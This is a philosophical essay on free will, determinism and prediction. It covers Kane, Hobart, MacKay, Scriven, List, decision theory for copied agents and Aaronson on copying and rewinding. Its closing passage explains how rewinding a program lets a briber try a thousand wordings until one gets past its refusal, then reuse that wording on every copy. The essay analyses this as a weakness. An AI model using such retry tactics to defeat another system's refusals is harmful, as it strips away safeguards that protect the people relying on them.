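Kane's standard example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She wants to help and to get to the meeting, and he describes her as trying to do both. Each effort gets in the way of the other, so the result is undetermined. But whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do for her own reasons, unlike someone with a twitch.

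On Kane's view, a woman and her exact duplicate might act alike for years and still be free. They would start to act differently only when each was torn between two options, and the difference might then grow, as it does between two of MacKay's word machines that happen to print different first words. Suppose one woman stops to help and becomes generous, while the other hurries on and becomes ruthless. Each did what she was trying to do. But nothing distinguished them until that moment, so the first seems lucky to have become the better person. Kane's defender can say that people may be responsible for what they did even if nothing explains why they did that rather than something else. I think this is the best reply available, but anyone who gives it has to accept that luck was involved and argue that it doesn't matter.

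In *Free Agents* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell gives indeterminism a different role. He argues that the smallest physical events do not fully determine what will happen, so the organisation of a whole animal, including its goals and what it has learned, can determine the rest. Animals can also use the noise in their nervous systems, which may produce options they would otherwise have missed. They then choose among the options for reasons.

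If so, Alice's replays might turn out differently because a convincing lie occurs to her in only some of them. Chance affects what she thinks of, and she decides what to do. This avoids part of the luck objection, but a pseudo-random generator could supply the ideas just as well. Real indeterminism is then needed only for Mitchell's first claim, that an animal's goals could make no difference if physics had already determined everything.

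### Hobart's reversal

R. E. Hobart defended the opposite view in the journal *Mind* in 1934, in a paper whose title states his thesis, "Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It". Hobart was the pen name of Dickinson Miller, an American philosopher who had studied under James. He argued that an act belongs to a person because it comes from that person's character, wishes and reasons. To the extent that these do not determine the act, it happens to the person, like a leg that suddenly kicks. According to Peped, Van Inwagen calls this kind of reasoning the "*Mind* argument" because so much of it appeared in that journal.

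Hobart's view fits how people judge Alice. A friend who thinks she is honest expects her to tell the truth in all thousand replays. Finding that she had lied in 300 of them would make the friend trust her less, and would hardly be evidence that she was freer than anyone had thought. We would expect someone who acts on settled reasons to behave the same way under identical conditions.

James's walk home is different because nothing in his character favoured one street over the other, so it would not have mattered if he had decided by tossing a coin. The same could be said of most choices between tea and coffee. Hobart's argument is strongest for choices that people have good reasons to make one way.

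Hobart's opponents can ask where the character came from. Suppose that Alice lies in all thousand replays because her parents trained her to. Her lies express her character perfectly, but Kane would deny that she was responsible for them unless she had some part in forming that character. This demand is natural but hard to satisfy. If Alice formed her character by choosing, she chose either from an earlier character, which raises the same question, or without one, which brings back the luck objection. Hobart could reply that the demand goes too far and it is enough for the character to be hers now.

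### Chalk and algebra

MacKay rejected the usual picture of how a decision is related to the brain, in which a decision is a kind of push that can move the body only if it finds a gap among the physical causes. In that picture, if physiologists find a physical cause for every event in the brain, no gap is left and the decision can do nothing.

MacKay compared the mind to an algebra problem and the brain to the ink it is written in. A chemist could describe all the ink on the page without mentioning algebra, and a mathematician could describe the whole problem without mentioning ink. Neither would have left out part of what is there, and it would be a mistake to look for the place where the algebra acts on the ink. MacKay called such descriptions *complementary*.

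In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay still allowed a relation of cause and effect between a decision and a person's responsibility, and another between events in the brain and movements of the body. He objected to using physical causality to link the two vocabularies. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960) explained this with a ship that signals by lamp. An observer on shore could record the flashes exactly enough for someone to reproduce them, but only a person who reads the code will know that the ship is in trouble. The flashes embody the message rather than cause it, because a cause and its effect are two events, and here there is only one. A brain process embodies a decision in the same way.

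MacKay ties responsibility to the description of an act in terms of decisions, so he thinks we should ask "was the act the outcome of a decision?" If his body jerks against his will, he can disclaim responsibility because he did not decide to move. The jerk's physical cause is not what excuses him, since deliberate movements may have physical causes too. In 1960 he gave the example of a girl who said, "It ain't my fault, it's my glands". A full physical account of what she did may include her glands, but that does not mean she made no choice.

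Charles Coulson, who chaired the 1952 meeting, applied the idea to Julius Caesar crossing the Rubicon. Caesar felt free to cross or not and must have struggled over it, while a good historian tries to show why the crossing was inevitable. Coulson thought both were right, as long as nobody mixed the language of the actor with that of the spectator.

On this view, the result of MacKay's test has no bearing on responsibility. If two identical people in identical circumstances both choose to steal a coat, each has made a decision and is responsible for it. When a questioner, Major C. W. Hume, raised the possibility of random noise in brain cells, MacKay allowed that some cells might be significantly indeterminate, but said that such noise was not the right kind of indeterminacy for responsibility. His enthusiasm for random elements in 1952 was about making an artefact more imaginative, which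 is a separate question from responsibility.

C. D. Curling, another speaker in 1952, pointed out that two descriptions that seem to conflict may be complementary, but one of them may also be wrong, and MacKay had given no rule for telling which. MacKay agreed that this was "the real problem". In the case of Caesar, "he could have turned back" and "he could not have turned back" seem to contradict each other, and assigning one to an actor and the other to a spectator does not by itself remove the contradiction.

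MacKay's comparison with chalk can be used against him. He says that a figure on a blackboard cannot change unless the chalk changes. If a decision likewise cannot change unless the brain process changes, and the brain process could not have gone differently, then it seems the decision could not have either. An opponent can therefore accept that decision and brain process are one event and still ask whether that event could have gone differently. MacKay's fuller answer depends on a further argument about predictions that the person concerned would be wrong to believe.

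His test of responsibility also relies on people knowing what they have decided. He wrote that a person asked whether an act was of his will knows directly what the question means and can answer it. But Clara would presumably say yes even when the device had scrambled her deliberation. MacKay described patients whose brains surgeons had stimulated electrically. One whose hand moved said that it had moved itself, but stimulation elsewhere in the brain made a man say that he was thirsty, as if the thirst were his own. If a surgeon could produce a decision in this way, the patient might sincerely claim it as his own. To exclude such cases, MacKay would have to define a decision more fully, probably by requiring it to come from the person's own deliberation.

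### Can a caused thought be valid?

Martyn Cundy argued that reason cannot be the product of any mechanism. He took the argument from C. S. Lewis's *Miracles*, which quotes J. B. S. Haldane. The argument is that if the motions of atoms in someone's brain wholly determine what he thinks, he has no reason to suppose that his beliefs are true, and so no reason to believe that his brain is made of atoms. If reason were the product of a mechanism, Cundy said, no thought would be valid, nobody could claim that any science was true, and nobody could be responsible for anything.

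MacKay agreed that it would be difficult to call reason a "product" of mechanical causes, but denied that a mechanical account of the brain treats it as one. The conclusions of a deterministic computer are not products of its electrical causes in that sense. Showing that a conclusion follows requires the language of mathematics or logic. He said asking whether reason is mechanical makes no more sense than asking whether algebra is chalky.

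The circuit that works out whether rain is coming in shows what is right about this reply. An engineer can explain its answer by tracing voltages, a logician can show that the answer follows, and both accounts can be true. A faulty circuit's wrong answer has electrical causes too, so having causes cannot be what makes an answer invalid.

A version of Cundy's worry remains. Someone who learns that a mechanism produces her beliefs may want to know whether the mechanism is sound, and MacKay's point about language does not answer that question. She could check her conclusions against observations and other people's reasoning, as an engineer tests a calculator against known sums, though she would be using her own reasoning to do it. It would not help if her beliefs were uncaused, since a calculator that gave some answers at random would be less trustworthy. So if Haldane's argument works against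 determined thoughts, it works at least as well against random ones.

### Options that a machine will not take

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, recalls that "free will" used to mean that, at least sometimes, people deciding between two incompatible courses of action are able to take either. This is his own definition, and it does not mention chance. The dispute is over what "able" means. In *Thinking about Free Will*, van Inwagen imagines a prisoner in a deterministic world who is able to escape but is not going to. Her ability would have to be an ability to make events take a course they are not going to take. He thinks this is too much to credit anyone with, but other philosophers give "able" a more ordinary meaning that a deterministic machine could satisfy.

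In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher distinguished two kinds of machine. One has a fixed response for each situation. The other, which he called a choice machine, works out what would happen if it took each available action, then takes the one whose result it ranks highest.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel. It calculates that the bridge would take 20 minutes and the tunnel 15, so it takes the tunnel. In a thousand exact replays, it takes the tunnel every time. But to compare the two routes, it had to consider the bridge as something it might do. "It could have taken the bridge" then means that the bridge was open, the robot was capable of crossing it, and it would have done so if it had expected the bridge to be quicker. None of this is true of a tram whose rails lead into the tunnel.

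This reading usefully lets determinists distinguish the robot from the tram, but "would have, if" does not always mean "could have". Suppose a fault makes the robot record every bridge as taking a thousand minutes. The robot would still have crossed if it had expected the bridge to be quicker, but it can never expect that. Someone terrified of bridges is in a similar position. The account therefore needs a further condition, perhaps that the machine's estimates respond properly to evidence.

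Christopher Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the cyberneticists) and Daniel Dennett used chess programs to argue that exact replays are the wrong way to find out what a machine can do. Suppose a program loses a game in which castling would have saved it, and its designer wants to know whether it could have castled. If she reruns the game with every digit the same, including the pseudo-random ones, the program will never castle. A program whose programmer forgot to include castling will never castle either, so she cannot use an exact replay to tell the two programs apart.

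The designer will learn more by changing the conditions slightly. She might give the program a different seed, a little more time or a position with one pawn moved. If it castles in some of these games, it has the ability and narrowly failed to use it. The other program will not castle in any of them. We judge human abilities in much the same way. When a golfer misses a short putt, we say she could have holed it, because she usually holes putts like that one.

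Critics will object that a person on trial is accused of one act on one occasion. His good behaviour on similar occasions shows that he has a general ability to behave well, but they want to know whether he could have used that ability on the occasion in question, with everything as it was. Taylor and Dennett think nothing useful depends on the answer, while Van Inwagen thinks this is what the question of free will is about. No experiment with chess programs could settle this disagreement.

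### One state of mind, two states of the brain

The philosopher Christian List (2014) accepts that free will requires more than one possible future, but argues that people can have this even if physics is deterministic. His reason is that many different physical states of a brain and its surroundings can amount to the same state of a person, described by what that person believes, wants and intends.

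A toy model with four physical states illustrates the idea. Each state leads to exactly one act, so the physics is deterministic.

| Physical state | State of the person | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | torn between tea and coffee | chooses tea |
| 2 | torn between tea and coffee | chooses coffee |
| 3 | wants tea | chooses tea |
| 4 | wants tea | chooses tea |

Someone in physical state 1 will certainly choose tea. But a complete description of her as a person is only that she is torn between the drinks, which is compatible with her choosing either. On List's account, an act is possible for a person if at least one physical state that could realise her present state as a person leads to it. Both drinks are therefore possible for her.

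List argues that if the best psychological theory allows a person two acts, both are possible in the sense that matters for choosing. One might object, as with the baker's system, that the second act seems possible only because we don't know the physical details. List rejects this because beliefs and choices belong to psychology, which describes people rather than molecules.

The model also shows that whether her choice can vary depends on which state is repeated. If the person is put back into physical state 1, she will choose tea every time, but if she is put back into the state of being torn, through whichever physical state happens to realise it, her choices will vary. MacKay's test, applied to the whole internal state, concerns the first kind of replay, while List's alternatives appear only in the second.

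List's alternatives raise van Inwagen's problem. If physical states 1 and 2 are equally common, she will choose tea in about half of the second kind of replay, and nothing about her as a person explains which half. List has found real alternatives in a deterministic world, but they also introduce luck. In the model, someone who simply wants tea has no alternative, although few people would call her less free than someone who cannot decide. List could answer that real states of mind have far more than two physical realisations, and that a few of these would probably lead even a determined tea drinker to choose coffee.

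Alternatives of this kind are also not enough for free will. A roulette wheel has them too, since a wheel described only as "spinning" can stop on any number. List therefore requires agency and control as well, so that the act comes from the agent's own intentions.

In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied criteria from Dennett and List to software agents. One of his examples was Voyager, which uses a language model to set itself tasks in the video game Minecraft and write code to carry them out. He concluded that such an agent has *functional* free will, meaning that we cannot explain or predict its behaviour well without treating it as having goals, facing real alternatives and controlling what it does.

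A language model that samples its words with a pseudo-random generator is a fairly literal case of List's table. Two runs can have the same instructions, memory and goal but different seeds, and the agent may mine for iron in one and build a shelter in the other. Both acts are possible if the agent is described only by its goals and plans, but only one is possible once the description includes the seed and the arithmetic is repeatable.

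The word "functional" makes the claim easier to defend, but it also limits it. Needing to describe an agent in terms of goals does not show that the goals are its own, and Cundy would have said that they belonged to whoever built it. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, offers a way to make that complaint more precise. She treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how behaviour is controlled, and she does not require indeterminism. A system is more autonomous if its past experience shapes its responses, if it developed its controlling mechanisms itself, and if it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them.

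By Boden's standards, a thermostat has almost no autonomy. Voyager has some, because it stores and reuses the skills it learns, but people supplied the language model that does its reasoning, and it cannot revise that model. Its autonomy by these standards would be the same whether the program ran with a fixed seed or a new one each time.

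## Whether an agent that can be copied or predicted still chooses

Anyone with an exact copy of a deterministic agent could find out what the agent was going to do by giving the copy the same inputs earlier and watching it. Two deterministic machines that start in the same state and receive the same inputs must act alike. If somebody could predict a person this way, her deliberation might seem a formality, because someone else would know the result before she began.

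The method becomes unreliable if the owner of the copy tells the agent the result. Suppose a scientist has a copy of Ann and asks it what it wants for breakfast. The copy chooses porridge, and he tells Ann that she will too. Ann now has an input that the copy did not have, so the copy's choice no longer shows what she will do. MacKay based a defence of free choice on this difficulty.

### A prediction that its subject should not believe

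MacKay came across the problem around 1952, when he imagined inspecting parts of his own brain. In a passage that Coghill quotes, he explained that he could not see some states of his visual system, because seeing them would change them. Somebody else could describe those states to him, but believing the description would change the part of his brain that records what he believes. Coghill reports that MacKay compared this to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where every sound that comes out goes back in and the system howls instead of settling down.

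He read a paper on the subject in Venice in September 1958 and published a revised version in *Mind* in 1960 as "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", according to WOSC's *Donald MacKay*, a list of his publications. For the sake of argument, he assumed that the brain is completely deterministic and that a "super-scientist" can observe it without disturbing it. The argument then has five steps:

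1. A person's beliefs correspond to the state of part of her brain, so a change in what she believes requires a change in that part.
2. The scientist writes down the complete state of her brain and calculates from it what she will choose.
3. If she reads the prediction and believes it, her brain changes, so it is no longer in the state from which he calculated.
4. She would therefore be wrong to believe the prediction, although he is right to believe it as long as he keeps it to himself.
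5. Until she has chosen, no complete prediction of her choice has an unconditional claim on her assent.

MacKay called such a choice *logically indeterminate* for the person making it, but he did not think this indeterminacy applied to every prediction about a brain. In *Man as a Mechanism*, he discussed a prediction of how fast someone will breathe. Reading the prediction may excite her and change the rate, but the scientist can allow for that. Suppose she takes 12 + *p*/5 breaths a minute when told she will take *p*. If he predicts 14, he will be wrong because she will take 14.8, but if he predicts 15, she will take 15.

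MacKay thought the scientist could not make such an allowance when describing the part of the brain that was "lying blank waiting to receive the description". That part would match the description only if it were already in the state that reading the description would produce. He concluded that the person would be right to believe instead that she has a decision to make, and that nobody will make it if she doesn't. This conclusion depends on a gap in what she can validly believe and doesn't require one in the physical causes in her brain.

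The argument leaves Ann with less than many defenders of free will want, because it does not enable her to surprise a scientist who keeps his prediction secret. In a 1971 reply to critics, which Coghill quotes, MacKay said that a person who thought he could falsify the observers' secret expectations "would be deluding himself". If the scientist seals his prediction in an envelope and Ann opens it after breakfast, she will find that it was correct.

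MacKay also held that anyone would be right to believe a true statement. He concluded that a prediction Ann would be wrong to believe could be "valid" for the scientist but not true, which is hard to accept. The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected that whatever is true for anybody is true for everybody. He compared the prediction with a statement that someone is mistaken about something, which that person cannot consistently believe. Similarly, "Ann has forgotten that it is Tuesday" may be true, but it would stop being true if Ann came to believe it.

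According to Coghill, MacKay partly accepted the comparison. He answered that Ann can accept such a statement once it is in the past tense, whereas a complete description of her present brain does not exist for her. But he also granted that she can accept the scientist's prediction after she has chosen, so the two cases remain very similar. Williams seems to be right that there can be truths about Ann that everyone except Ann can believe.

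### Porridge or prunes

After MacKay's talk, Major Hume suggested a way round the difficulty. A scientist might calculate that if he tells a man he will choose porridge, the man will choose prunes "out of cussedness". The scientist can then write down "prunes" and say "porridge", and what he wrote will be correct. MacKay replied that the scientist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told. If the scientist told him the prediction he really believed, it would no longer be valid.

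A better objection is that the scientist might find a prediction that remains correct after he announces it. Fink argues in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that in a deterministic world the effect of an announcement is one more physical process, so a prediction could take it into account. The scientist could look for such a prediction by telling one copy of Ann that it will choose porridge and another that it will choose prunes. If either copy does as he said, he can safely tell Ann the same.

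MacKay had considered such cases. He agreed that Ann would be right to believe such a prediction, but said that she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, since her disbelief could make it false. Coghill reports that MacKay thought a prediction had an unconditional claim on her assent only if she would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. The table applies this standard to the announcement "You will choose porridge".

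| Ann's disposition | If she believes it | If she disbelieves it | Unconditional claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestible | porridge | prunes | No, she would be right either way |
| Contrary | prunes | porridge | No, she would be wrong either way |
| Set on porridge | porridge | porridge | Yes |

The last row is a problem for MacKay. Coghill's example is that he always has the full English without the beans at hotel breakfasts. If an observer predicted this and told him, he would believe it and it would come true. MacKay could say that someone like this has already made up his mind, but then his argument covers only choices that are still open. A woman too honest to consider lying would have less of this freedom than one who was wavering, though people would not usually hold her less responsible for telling the truth.

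The suggestible Ann raises a different problem. If her brain is deterministic, the scientist knows both that she will choose porridge if she believes him and that she will believe him. MacKay can say that the scientist would have been wrong if she had disbelieved him, but she is not going to disbelieve him. Coghill distinguishes what a person would be correct to believe from what she is able to believe, and thinks MacKay attended only to the first.

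William Hasker, a philosopher who thought determinism would rule out freedom, objected in 1978 that no prediction could meet MacKay's standard. This is true of complete predictions, because they include Ann's belief in them, and that part would be false if she disbelieved them. But failing the standard doesn't show that the predicted event is up to Ann. "It will rain tomorrow, and you will believe this" fails for the same reason, even though she has no control over the rain.

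Fink thinks that MacKay's indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance. The person choosing does not know what she will choose, and she cannot have the answer in mind while she deliberates, because she would then regard the decision as already made. Fink suggests that someone who learned a true prediction of her choice could put the prediction out of her mind for a while and go back to deliberating, though he admits that this would be "a little schizophrenic". His account is less ambitious than MacKay's but easier to defend. To decide between porridge and prunes, Ann must treat both as possible, and she can do so even if she knows that she lives in a deterministic world.

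### Setting out to be unpredictable

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) discussed contrary dispositions like Ann's. He called a person *contrapredictive* if surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the difference in value between her best and worst options, and he said this was common in cards, business, love and war.

A person who wants to surprise a predictor could choose at random among *n* options, and the predictor would then guess correctly one time in *n*. But if she can work out what he expects, she can do something else and surprise him every time. Compared with choosing at random, this gains her an average of 1/*n* of the value of a surprise, or half its value when she has two options.

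Scriven thought this made some choices impossible to predict even in secret. He assumed that the chooser has all the predictor's information and can draw conclusions from it before she acts. Suppose the information implies that she will choose *A*. She works this out and chooses *B*, so some of the information must be false. If all of it is true, it cannot imply any particular choice. The predictor might still guess correctly, but he could have no rational confidence in his guess.

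Scriven compared this result with MacKay's. MacKay had argued that the chooser could not believe a prediction, while Scriven argued that the predictor could not reach one. Scriven's conclusion is stronger, but it applies only to people who want to defeat predictions and know enough to do it.

Scriven said that a third person watching them both could predict what each would do only if the chooser didn't know what the third person knew, or didn't mind proving him right. With *n* options, she can defeat up to *n* − 1 predictors at once by choosing an option that none of them has named.

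He also considered predictions about groups. Herbert Simon had shown that a pollster can sometimes publish an accurate forecast by allowing for its effect on voters, much as MacKay's scientist allowed for the effect on breathing. Scriven pointed out that this may fail if the effect changes suddenly. Suppose a candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote, but a tenth of the electorate will desert her if the forecast says she will win. Then no forecast the pollster could publish would be right. If he forecasts 55 per cent, she gets 45 and loses. If he forecasts 45, nobody deserts her and she gets 55.

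In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Richardson identified a gap in Scriven's proof about individual choosers. They pointed out that the predictor and the chooser each need time to calculate, and that the time one needs depends on how much calculating the other does, because each has to reproduce the other's reasoning, including the other's attempt to do the same.

Suppose, as a simple case, that the chooser needs at least one more step to discover the prediction than the predictor takes to make it, and that he needs at least one more step to predict her choice than she takes to make it. If she has time for 900 steps and he has time for 1,000, he can finish. She runs out of time before she discovers his prediction and has to choose on some other basis, which he has foreseen. If she has time for 1,100 steps, he runs out of time and can only guess. Either can beat a given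 opponent by having more time, but they cannot both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

Scriven's proof assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise. They thought it was easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous. It may mean that each can do enough against an opponent whose limit is already fixed, or that both can do enough against each other. The proof needs the second meaning, and they saw no reason to believe it. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't help him, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop.

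They accepted that for any given predictor there could be a chooser whom he cannot predict. But Scriven had not shown that there could be a chooser whom no predictor could predict.

Even that stronger conclusion would not have refuted determinism, as Scriven recognised. He thought a contrapredictive person's actions may have causes that others can discover afterwards, although nobody could have used them to predict those actions. Takács goes further and argues that scientific determinism contradicts itself, because no omniscient predictor can exist. This follows only if determinism implies that somebody inside the world could predict everything, but a machine can be deterministic even if nobody can work out in time what it will do.

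A simple device can defeat an announced prediction. An electrician could wire a box to light a red lamp when someone enters the prediction "green" and a green lamp when someone enters "red". The box is deterministic, and anyone can see how it works. Scriven said that it was simple to program a computer to be contrapredictive. An agent's ability to defeat predictions therefore does not show that it chooses in any sense that the box does not.

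Hume asked MacKay whether a computer could be in the situation he had described. MacKay agreed that a program could reproduce its logic, but said that a computer handles only the symbols for beliefs, so the question of what would be true *for the computer* does not arise. He added that brains do not believe things either, because only persons do. This seems to leave the matter open for artefacts, since he had argued in 1952 that an artefact might have a personality, just as a brain does. Such a personality would presumably have beliefs and, like Ann, could not accept a complete prediction of its own choice.

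### Playing against a copy

Someone may also know that she has a copy without being able to find out what it is doing. Suppose Ann and her exact copy sit in identical rooms and must each cooperate or defect. This is a version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, and these are Ann's winnings:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 5 | 1 |

The copy's winnings follow the same rule. If Ann and the copy are deterministic and have identical inputs, they cannot choose differently, so the outcomes that pay 5 and 0 will not occur. Either both will cooperate and get 3, or both will defect and get 1. It seems obvious that Ann should cooperate.

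David Lewis disagreed. In his 1979 paper "Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem", he held that it is rational to defect however alike the two players are. Ann's choice has no effect on her copy, and she does better by defecting whatever the copy does. She gets 5 rather than 3 if it cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if it defects. This is the reasoning of *causal decision theory*, on which an agent should judge an act by what it would cause.

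The Newcomb problem in Lewis's title is a puzzle about prediction. A player can take a closed box, or take both the box and a thousand pounds on the table. A predictor has already put a million pounds in the box if he expected her to leave the thousand, and nothing if he expected her to take it. Lewis argued that this is the same problem as the Prisoners' Dilemma, because a copy's choice can serve as a prediction of the player's own. He would take the thousand, since the million is already either in the box or not.

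Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recommended cooperating with such a twin in their 2017 paper "Functional Decision Theory". They thought an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. Two calculators working out 17 × 3 will both show 51, although neither affects the other. Ann and her copy are likewise working out the answer to the same question. If the answer is "cooperate", each gets 3, and if it is "defect", each gets 1.

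*Evidential decision theory* also favours cooperation, but for another reason. Under this theory, Ann should choose the act that would be the best news about what she will get, and her cooperation would be excellent evidence that her copy is cooperating. The copy need not be exact. If it makes the same choice as Ann with probability *r*, whichever choice that is, she can expect 3*r* if she cooperates and *r* + 5(1 − *r*), or 5 − 4*r*, if she defects. Cooperating is better when *r* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

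A defender of Lewis can say that cooperators do well only because their copies also cooperate, and that each of them would have done better still by defecting. But that claim makes sense only if we imagine Ann defecting while her copy cooperates. That requires some difference between them, perhaps a tiny one in Ann's brain just before she decides, and then they would no longer be exact copies. Ann could get the payoff of 5 only in a situation that the example rules out.

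Functional decision theory has a similar difficulty. Suppose the function Ann is working out in fact gives "defect". To consider cooperating, she must ask what would happen if it gave "cooperate", which is like asking what would happen if 17 × 3 were 52. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no complete theory of how to reason about such suppositions.

The two sides therefore disagree about what Ann is doing when she chooses. Lewis treats a choice as an event in one place, and thinks she should hold fixed everything it does not affect, including what her copy does. For Yudkowsky and Soares, choosing is settling the result of a calculation, and she should consider everywhere that calculation happens. Both views allow that Ann chooses even if she and her copy must act alike, and each of them still has to compare the options.

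The exact match is also easy to lose. If someone tells Ann that she is the original and tells the copy that it is the copy, their inputs differ and they may choose differently. If each tossed her own coin, they would differ about half the time, but that would not help them here, because when they differ they get 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 each, less than the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

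### Copying and rewinding

In the 2013 paper *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wondered whether physics might prevent anyone from making an exact copy of a person. He explored what he called "Knightian freedom", a kind of physical unpredictability that "goes beyond probabilistic unpredictability". The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainties to which nobody can attach odds. The decay of a radium atom lacks this freedom because physicists know its odds very accurately.

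Aaronson looked for such freedom in the universe's initial conditions rather than its laws. Some particles might have carried a quantum state undisturbed since the early universe, and might then influence events in a person's brain. Nobody could know enough about that state to give even the probabilities of what the person would do. Nobody could copy it either, because under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state.

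The operator of an ordinary computer program can save its complete state, run a hundred copies of it, or return it to an earlier moment and start again. In a 2024 talk about what remains special about human beings, Aaronson suggested that being open to copying and rewinding in this way might separate AI systems from people. The suggestion depends on whether a copy of a person that left out all the delicate quantum details of the brain would still think and act as the person does, which is not yet known. If it would, people can in principle be copied too.

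Fink doubts that those details matter. He reports that the vast majority of neuroscientists think they can describe the relevant brain processes without quantum theory, and adds that "unpredictable" is in any case a very poor explanation of what "free" means. Why Evolution Is True's *A computer scientist finds the question of free will uninteresting* (2019) instead criticises Aaronson for saying in a television interview that physical determinism is not the important question. Aaronson had been careful to limit his claim, saying that other aspects of free will might be outside the scope of science.

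MacKay had no objection to copying a personality. In 1952 he said that someone could reproduce a destroyed artefact's personality in a new mechanism. R. J. C. Harris assumed he meant the same valves and relays in a different arrangement, but MacKay said he did not. He thought a personality, like an algebra problem, could be the same in another material, "whether it were mediated in copper or protoplasm".

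His remarks on the resurrection of the body suggest that he was thinking of one mechanism replacing another, and he did not discuss what would happen if somebody built two. Both would begin with the same memories and intentions, but they would then see different things and come to differ. So even if the personality is a single pattern, the two would soon be separate agents making their own decisions. If one of them committed a crime a year later, it would be odd to punish the other.

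MacKay suspected that nobody can analyse a personality without disturbing it, in which case someone copying a living person could not be sure of getting an exact copy. This view is close to Aaronson's, but the two differ over how much it matters. MacKay held that a decision someone could copy would still be a decision, and that the person who made it would still be responsible for it.

Rewinding does, however, make an agent easier to manipulate, even if it leaves the agent able to choose. Suppose that a program refuses bribes, but that about one in a thousand ways of wording the offer would persuade it. A briber who makes one offer will almost certainly fail, but one who can rewind the program and try a thousand wordings has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The program can't become suspicious, because it restarts each time with no memory of the earlier offers. Once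 the briber has found a wording that works, he can use it on every copy.

The program weighs the offer every time and eventually accepts for its own reasons. But it has lost the protection that people get from remembering what others have already tried on them. A person would lose the same protection if somebody had a good enough copy of her to practise on. She might hear only the one offer that her copy accepted after refusing 999 others.
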